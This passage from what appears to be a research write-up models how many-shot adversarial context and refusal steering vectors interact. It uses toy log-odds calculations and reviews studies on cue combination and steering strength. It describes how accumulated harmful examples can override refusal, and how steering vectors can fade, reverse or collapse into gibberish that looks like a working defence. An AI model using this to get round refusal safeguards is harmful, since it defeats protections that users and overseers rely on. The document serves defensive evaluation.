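The weighted sum predicted the models' preferences well, with an R² of 0.69 to 0.86. Following only the more confident source did much worse, so the preferences reflected both sources. Adding an interaction term, which lets each source's weight depend on the other's strength, raised R² by at most 0.001. The weakness of both sources in the test combinations doesn't fully explain this, because the interaction still added almost nothing when Barua and colleagues fitted the rules to all 36 combinations.

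Barua and colleagues also tested the weights on new kinds of damage. They blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the passages to stay fluent but give less and less support for the answer. The old weights predicted the results almost as well as new ones, with R² differing by at most 0.021.

Without those weights, however, R² fell to between 0.48 and 0.72. Every fitted weight was below 1, ranging from 0.43 to 0.93, so each source counted for less when the other was present than it did alone. Some of this reduction may come from noise in the measurements for individual questions, which tends to pull fitted weights towards zero. The weights were higher, and many were close to 1, when Barua and colleagues fitted them to averages over questions.

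If a weight is below 1, the effects are not strictly additive. Among prompts that contained both a passage and an image, the effects added up, but including the second source changed the effect of the first. An experimenter who measured context and steering only separately could predict their joint effect only as an unweighted sum. That prediction might be poor until the experimenter had tested a few combinations to estimate the weights.

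An experimenter with a refusal vector also faces a harder extrapolation than Barua and colleagues did. They fitted their weights where at least one source was intact and predicted what happened when both were weaker, whereas the experimenter wants to predict what happens when both influences are strong.

### Departures from the ideal observer

Two other studies tested whether models combine sources as Ernst and Banks's formula prescribes. In both, the models had to give a numerical estimate, so the studies concern averaging rather than adding.

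Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on a new benchmark, BayesBench. The tasks included using text, an image or both to estimate the ratio of two lines' lengths and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. When they blurred the image in the line-ratio task, many of the models correctly relied on it less, since blurring made it less reliable.

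GPT-5 Mini gave the image too much weight in the path task. Its error was about 1% of a constant guess's error with text alone and about 20% with the image alone. If those errors are treated as standard deviations, the formula gives the image about 1/400 of the total weight, but the image still influenced the combined answers. Llama 4 Maverick's combined answers were more accurate than the formula's weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers. A flexible statistical model that allows for interactions also predicted them better than a weighted average did. Predictions from single sources can therefore overestimate or underestimate the accuracy of the combined answers, depending on the model.

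Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, varied the reliability of both sources. Six models estimated a marker's position on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob, with varying blur and noise, and a sentence gave its position as an interval, such as a range of 0.5 on a line of length 1. They calculated the ideal weights from each model's errors when it had only one source.

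All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer would have, but the increase was too small. When the ideal weight rose by 0.10, the actual weight rose by 0.011 in the worst model and 0.082 in the best. If the ideal observer treats the interval as a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, the range becomes 0.023 to 0.099. How close a model comes to the ideal therefore depends partly on what the experimenter assumes about the errors.

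The averages also obscured how the models answered individual trials. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. A weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that the model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others, without blending the two in any one answer. Similarly, a steered model's average compliance might follow a smooth additive curve even if either the context or the vector alone decided each reply.

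Xie and Alanwar also gave two models that control a simulated robot arm an instruction that conflicted with the scene. In one set of tasks, only the instruction had identified the task during training, and the model OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction 97% of the time. In another set, the arrangement of objects had always identified the task, so the same model had learned to ignore the redundant instruction and followed the new one at most 1% of the time.

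The second robot model, π0.5, behaved differently in that set, completing the instructed task in 28% of trials, the task that matched the scene in 30%, and neither in 42%. Two conflicting influences can therefore produce an outcome that neither one promotes. With a refusal vector, that outcome might be gibberish or an incoherent partial refusal.

### A test for refusal vectors

Predicting combinations from context alone and steering alone, the hardest of the held-out tests described earlier, takes only a simple sum if the effects add. If L(N, m) is the log-odds of compliance with N examples and steering strength m, the prediction is

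L(N, m) = L(N, 0) + L(0, m) − L(0, 0)

The last term subtracts the baseline, which would otherwise be counted twice. In the joint model, with 36 examples and m = 1, context alone gives log-odds of 2, steering alone gives −6, and the baseline is −4. The prediction is therefore 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, or 50% compliance. If compliance were 73%, the log-odds would be 1, and steering would have lost half its effect, lowering the log-odds by 1 instead of 2. If the joint result matched whichever influence alone gave log-odds further from zero, compliance would stay at the steering-only level of 0.25%.

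This prediction doesn't depend on how quickly the returns from adding examples diminish, because the experimenter measures the effect of each context amount directly. As before, the experimenter first has to allow for any floor or lapse rate.

Bigelow and colleagues already have results for every combination needed to test this on personas. One could fit only the unsteered results and the results without examples, then predict all the others. This would be a stricter test than holding out all the results at some steering strengths.

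### Choosing a reference point

For refusal, the effect of steering alone is difficult to measure because a steered model rarely complies without adversarial context. At a true compliance rate of 0.25%, 400 requests have a 37% chance of producing no compliance, which would leave the log-odds without a finite estimate. Even if the model complies once, the margin of error on the log-odds is about 2 in either direction. The prediction for 36 examples would then range from roughly 11% to 89% compliance, which is too wide to be useful.

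It would be better to measure the effect of steering where compliance is more common. If the effects add, any context amount can serve as the reference. With 16 examples, the formula becomes

L(N, m) = L(N, 0) + L(16, m) − L(16, 0)

In the joint model, steering lowers compliance at 16 examples from 50% to 12%. With 400 independent replies per condition, the model predicts compliance of about 38% to 62% at 36 examples. This range is narrow enough to detect the loss of half the steering effect, which would raise compliance to 73%.

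However, this version can't detect a change in the effect of steering between 0 and 16 examples. Such a change is plausible. Barua and colleagues found that a source had less effect once another was present, and an exploratory experiment by Bigelow and colleagues also suggests that the effect of steering could change. They computed steering vectors from prompts with different numbers of examples, and the vector's direction changed abruptly when they added the first example. An experimenter who can read the probability of compliance from the model's output should therefore use both reference points.

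### When pooling breaks the sum

Log-odds can also produce a false interaction if the experimenter pools requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests have log-odds of −4 with no context and the other half have −8. For every request, 36 examples add 6 and steering subtracts 2, so the effects are additive. The last column gives the log-odds of the average compliance rate.

| Condition | Easier requests | Harder requests | All requests pooled |
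|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no steering | −4 | −8 | −4.7 |
| No examples, m = 1 | −6 | −10 | −6.7 |
| 36 examples, no steering | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 36 examples, m = 1 | 0 | −4 | −1.1 |

Steering lowers the pooled log-odds by 2 without examples but by only 1.1 with them. Adding the two separately measured effects predicts 12% compliance for the combination, but the actual rate is 26%. An experimenter would conclude that context weakens the vector, even though the vector has exactly the same effect on every request.

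This happens because, with 36 examples, almost all of the compliance comes from the easier requests. Steering can roughly halve compliance with those requests, but the harder ones contribute so little that it can hardly reduce the pooled rate any further. A hierarchical model avoids the problem if the experimenter tests the same requests in several conditions. Barua and colleagues avoided it by predicting the log-odds for each question separately.

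After allowing for this, it makes sense to report the prediction without fitted weights first, because it uses only single-influence measurements. If it fails, the experimenter can fit weights to some of the combinations and test them on the rest, including the longest contexts and strongest steering. The size of the error in log-odds is more useful than R² here, because a model could explain most of the variation across conditions and still underestimate compliance in the few where an override is most likely.

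### Is a vector evidence?

One might object that cue integration has nothing to do with steering. Sight and touch both carry information about the height of a ridge, but a refusal vector carries no information about the request, since it is the same list of numbers whether the user asks about explosives or yoga. Because the vector isn't an estimate of anything, it has no errors that could be independent of the errors in the context.

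In Bigelow and colleagues' model, the vector acts as a shifted prior. To do this, it only has to change the log-odds by the same amount in every context, whether or not it is informative.

The closest evidence on refusal itself concerns system prompts rather than vectors. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, including some that emphasised refusing unsafe requests and some that emphasised answering directly. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under the refusal prompts, where the average criterion was 0.30, than under the answering prompts, where it was 0.55 (lower values mean more refusal). At a sensitivity of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The prompts had smaller and less consistent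 effects on sensitivity. Three of the models were tested on only about 30 requests each, and the other ten on 850.

An instruction can change a model's readiness to refuse without much affecting its ability to recognise harm. This is roughly the effect a shifted prior would have. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered models towards acting. Neither result shows that the shift stays the same size as adversarial context accumulates.

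Models also don't always give a prior its proper weight. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were. Raising this share from 20% to 80% mainly moved the criterion, but post-training shifted five of six model families from using the stated share too little to using it too much. In Barua and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave the prior only 0.53 to 0.66 of its full weight once text and images were present. If a refusal vector is a shifted prior in a model like that, its effect without context will overstate its effect with context.

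*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) presents a more serious challenge. It describes experiments on Gemma 3 4B with multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. A fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, did so when the correct answer was already more likely, but it favoured the wrong answer when that was initially more likely. The vector seems to have amplified the model's existing preference rather than pushed it in a constant direction.

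A refusal vector that multiplied the log-odds of compliance, instead of subtracting from them, would be dangerous, and a test without context wouldn't reveal it. Suppose one vector subtracts 2 and another multiplies by 1.5. With no examples, both move the log-odds from −4 to −6, which cuts compliance from 1.8% to 0.25%. With 36 examples, subtracting 2 lowers compliance from 88% to 50%, but multiplying by 1.5 raises it to 95%.

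Pure amplification doesn't fit the persona results. Multiplying log-odds of zero leaves them at zero, so amplification would never move the point where the persona becomes more likely than not. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering moved this point a long way. Lowet and Kurzeja's results on refusal are also evidence against amplification, because their vector lowered the success of conversation attacks that worked at least 95% of the time without it. However, their vector was active from the first turn, when the model was probably still inclined to refuse, so it may have stopped some conversations from reaching the point where amplification would do harm. A cleaner test would use a fixed set of examples, long enough that the unsteered model usually complies, and measure whether adding the vector lowers or raises compliance.

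## Where does additivity fail, and can the fit give warning?

An additive model fitted to weak steering and short contexts can't show whether additivity fails at the extremes, because such a failure may barely affect the milder data. The experimenter can check for it by leaving some combinations of strong steering and long context out of the fit and measuring the model's prediction errors on them.

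Most known failures of additivity were found in studies of personas and other concepts, so they apply to refusal only by analogy. The exception is a study of curvature, which tested refusal directly but without adversarial context.

### Very strong steering

Bigelow and colleagues tested steering strengths of up to 10 in either direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of persona-matching answers followed an S-shaped curve between strengths of −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two about nihilism. At much larger strengths, the rate drifted to 50%, which is chance on this task. This happened even with very long contexts, where moderate steering left the rate close to 100%.

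Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as steering strength grows, the next-token probabilities approach fixed values that are the same for every prompt, so context stops mattering. This happens because a language model rescales its activations to a standard size just before converting them into next-token probabilities. A small steering vector leaves most of the prompt's influence intact, but with a very large one, little remains after rescaling except the vector's own direction.

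A toy model with two activations shows the effect. The model divides both activations by their combined length, and the log-odds of compliance are −5 times the first normalized activation. A request gives activations of (3, 4) with no examples and (−3, 4) with many examples. The refusal vector adds to the first activation before normalization.

| Added to the first activation | Log-odds, no examples | Log-odds, many examples | Gap |
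|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 30 | −4.96 | −4.95 | 0.02 |

If context and steering were additive, the gap would be 6 in every row.

The drift is probably toward 50% in particular because the questionnaire is designed so that half of the persona's answers are "Yes". A model whose output no longer depends on the question answers "Yes" with the same probability every time, so it matches the persona half the time, whatever that probability is.

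Compliance need not settle at 50% under a refusal vector. If very strong steering produces endless apologies or nonsense, compliance falls to zero and the breakdown looks like a perfect defence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied steering with 12 concepts, none of them refusal. At a strength of 200, a few tokens dominated, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a vector representing joy. In some cases the most likely tokens were punctuation marks, and the text degenerated.

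The strength at which steering broke down also varied between personas, so a safe limit for one vector may be wrong for another. Steering toward narcissism broke down at the highest strength, but weak steering had the least effect on this persona, which also needed more examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model gets a weaker signal for narcissism from both steering and examples. Another possible reason, based on the theory, is that a shorter vector needs a larger multiplier both to work and to do damage. That wouldn't explain why narcissism needed more examples, so Bigelow and colleagues' explanation accounts for more of the results.

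### Vectors with no effect, or the wrong one

Bigelow and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini: the model may represent these personas non-linearly, their method may have built a poor vector, or the model may not represent the personas at all.

The joint model would fit a case like this by setting a to zero. Context and steering would then be perfectly additive, even though the steering had no effect. Anyone who reports that a refusal vector passed an additivity test therefore also needs to report the size of its effect.

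An average effect near zero could also hide large positive and negative effects that cancel out. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied how this might happen by measuring how much a model's response curves as the steering vector changes slightly in different directions. In a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes had large effects that varied erratically from one input to the next. The parts of a typical steering vector along these directions made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length.

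Vectors built to strengthen refusal weakened it in two of the three models tested. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering but only 36% to 44% with it, depending on the layer. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 62% to between 24% and 52%. With the sharp part of each vector removed, refusal rates rose to 88% to 98% in Qwen and 74% to 76% in Llama.

Each rate comes from 50 replies, scored mainly by searching for refusal phrases. Gibberish would count as a failure to refuse, so some of the drop may reflect gibberish rather than harmful help. With steering along the sharp directions alone at a strength of 5, between 70% and 100% of the replies in the refusal test were incoherent.

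The joint model subtracts the same a·m from every prompt's log-odds, but a vector's effect can differ between inputs, so additivity can fail. If changing the request can change the effect of steering, adding 50 harmful examples might change it too, though Azizi and colleagues didn't test this. The curvature they measured doesn't by itself contradict the joint model, because they measured it in −log P for a chosen first token, which is curved even when the log-odds follow a straight line.

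An experimenter can check for cancelling effects by comparing each request's log-odds with and without the vector, before averaging.

### Vectors computed with examples in the context

Researchers usually compute a refusal vector from requests that come alone, then apply it to requests that follow many examples. Bigelow and colleagues computed a vector for psychopathy with up to 128 examples in the context. The vector changed direction when they added the first example, and it also became much longer. After they scaled all the vectors to the same length, the ones computed with examples had weaker effects than the one computed without. They found this counter-intuitive and did not explain it.

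The theory of steering strength explains part of why additivity fails. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, a vector changes each token's score according to how much more likely that token is after one set of prompts than after the other. Adding examples to the prompts changes those probabilities, and therefore the vector.

It may also dilute the vector. After 50 answers that fit a persona, an answer that doesn't fit also breaks the pattern. The difference between the two sets of activations would then reflect that break as well as the persona, so the vector would be longer, but a smaller share of its length would represent the persona. This is a guess, but it fits both findings.

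*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) supports the general point that the source of the steering signal matters. In three models, how well steering worked varied substantially when the researchers changed only the context and position from which they took the activations. The best signals came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour.

Additivity could also fail if a model's response is curved, because the effect of a push then depends on where it starts, and examples move the starting point. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of curvature in a toy task. Llama 3.2 1B was given numbers drawn from a bell curve and learned to predict more of them. As the average of the numbers rose from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a curved path. Steering in a straight line from the 300 end towards the 700 end raised the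 predicted average, but when it reached 500 the predictions were far too spread out.

If refusal has a similar shape, a vector computed without examples could point in the wrong direction once examples have moved the activations. But this mismatch can't fully explain Bigelow and colleagues' result, because the vector computed without examples worked best.

To measure override, it makes sense to use the same steering vector at every context amount. Recomputing the vector for each context would change the steering and the context together, and the fitted interaction would mix the two.

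### Steering that depends on the activations

Additivity would be surprising for methods whose steering strength depends on the activations. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the strength is a linear function of the current activations. Besides their constant refusal vector, Lowet and Kurzeja tested a gated vector whose strength depends on the activations but can't fall below zero. They adapted it from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which argues that prompting works like steering with a different strength at each token.

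One reason to use context-dependent steering is that, in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), it stayed closer than constant steering to how the model behaves when a prompt asks for the same attribute. But if in-context examples change the activations, they also change the steering strength.

For example, suppose that harmful examples gradually switch a gate off, as the drift found by Chen and colleagues suggests they might. Let the strength be m with no examples and fall in proportion to √N, reaching zero at 64 examples. With a = 2, the steering term is

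−2m·(1 − √N/8) = −2m + 0.25·m·√N

The second part is an interaction because it depends on both m and N. A gate that can't go below zero would switch off at 64 examples, while a purely linear gate would go negative and start pushing the model towards compliance.

An interaction can also help the defender. If the sign of the second part were reversed, so that the gate responded more strongly as examples accumulated, N50 at m = 1 would be 64 instead of the 36 that additivity predicts (with b = −4 and k = 1).

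### A true interaction

Adding 0.25·m·√N to the joint model, with b = −4, k = 1, δ = 0.5 and a = 2, gives

Log-odds of compliance = −4 + √N − 2m + 0.25·m·√N

Setting this to zero gives √N50 = (4 + 2m)/(1 + 0.25m).

| Steering strength m | N50 if additive | N50 with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 36 | 23 |
| 2 | 64 | 28 |

With the interaction, the first unit of steering raises the threshold N50 by seven examples and the second by only five. Under additivity, each unit would add more than the last. Steering cannot raise N50 above 64, because with 64 examples the two steering terms cancel. With more than 64 examples, adding the refusal vector makes the model more likely to comply.

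### A false interaction

Lapses can also make a constant steering effect seem to fade. In the next table, steering at m = 1 always lowers the underlying log-odds by 2, the floor is zero, and the lapse rate is 0.20 with or without steering. The last column shows the drop an experimenter would calculate from the raw compliance rates.

| Harmful examples | Compliance without steering | Compliance at m = 1 | Apparent drop in log-odds |
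|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 2.00 |
| 16 | 40% | 9.5% | 1.84 |
| 36 | 70% | 40% | 1.27 |
| 64 | 79% | 70% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 80% | 79% | 0.08 |

Someone who ignored lapses would conclude that the vector had lost nearly 80% of its effect by 64 examples. Dividing each rate by 0.80 before taking log-odds gives a drop of 2 in every row.

In the true interaction, the drop at m = 1 is 2 with no examples, 1 with 16, 0.5 with 36, zero with 64 and −0.5 with 100. The effect of steering shrinks as context grows in both the true and the false interaction, but it changes sign only in the true one. A ceiling shared by both conditions can shrink the apparent effect of steering but can't reverse it. The experimenter may still miss the reversal if compliance at 100 examples is already so high that an increase is hard to measure.

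### Why mild settings give no warning

Suppose the true interaction holds, and an experimenter tests only 9, 16 and 25 examples, each with no steering and at m = 0.5. An additive model with b = −4.25, k = 1.0625 and a = 1 matches the true compliance rates in all six conditions to within 1.5 percentage points. It fits this well because steering has a weaker effect at these context amounts, and the model applies that weaker effect to every amount.

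An experimenter would need 2,700 independent replies in each condition to have about an 80% chance of detecting the interaction in these data at the usual 5% significance level. With 400, they would probably miss it and report that the additive model fits.

At m = 4 with 49 examples, the same additive model predicts 31% compliance, while the true rate is 88%. With 400 replies per condition, the 95% interval around the prediction would run from roughly 10% to 64%, which is wide but still excludes the true rate. Fifty requests at this setting would therefore reveal an error that thousands of trials under milder conditions had not revealed.

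Bigelow and colleagues' fits have the same limit, because nothing in the four fitted parameters indicates where steering stops behaving regularly.

### The checks, in order

The first check is to refit the curves with a floor and a separate lapse rate for each steering strength, which may make an apparent interaction disappear.

If the effect of steering still changes with context, the next step is to add an interaction term, c·m·N^(1−δ), and see whether it improves predictions on held-out data. A term like this hardly helped in Barua and colleagues' tests with text and images, so an experimenter shouldn't assume it is needed. It's useful to report c as the number of examples at which steering stops working, which is (a/c)^(1/(1−δ)). With a = 2, c = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, that number is 64. Small errors in c change it a lot, since a c of 0.15 would give 178 examples and 0.35 would give 33.

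The interaction term assumes a steady change, so it would miss a vector that works normally up to m = 3 and then collapses. The third check is therefore to fit the model without the results for the strongest steering with the longest context, then test how well it predicts them. The experimenter also needs results for strong steering with a shorter context and for the long context without steering. If the additive model is already wrong in one of those conditions, the likelier cause is that steering or context levels off by itself. An error that appears only when both are extreme suggests an interaction.

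The last check is to read the replies for incoherence, particularly at the corner. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that stronger steering tended to keep increasing the intended behaviour after fluency and instruction-following had begun to fall, so a score for the behaviour alone would have missed the decline.

Damage can also grow when the prompts change. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested difference-in-means vectors for Gemma 2 2B on prompts in English and four other languages. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the request. The vectors increased the target concept by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, but fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages, and relevance fell by 0.27 and 0.61. Long adversarial contexts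 are also unlike the prompts that researchers use to build vectors, so they might do similar damage, but neither study tested them.

The theory of steering strength suggests a version of this check that takes little compute and that an experimenter can run before the main experiment. The experimenter gives the steered model several unrelated requests and compares its next-token probabilities. If these are nearly the same for every request, the steering is overriding the prompt and m is too high. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding this upper limit on m first, then choosing a lower value that keeps the loss of quality acceptable.

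Incoherence can make a failed defence look better than the additive model predicted. Suppose the model predicts 31% compliance at the corner, but only 5 of 100 replies comply. If 90 of the others are gibberish and 5 are refusals, then half of the coherent replies give harmful help.
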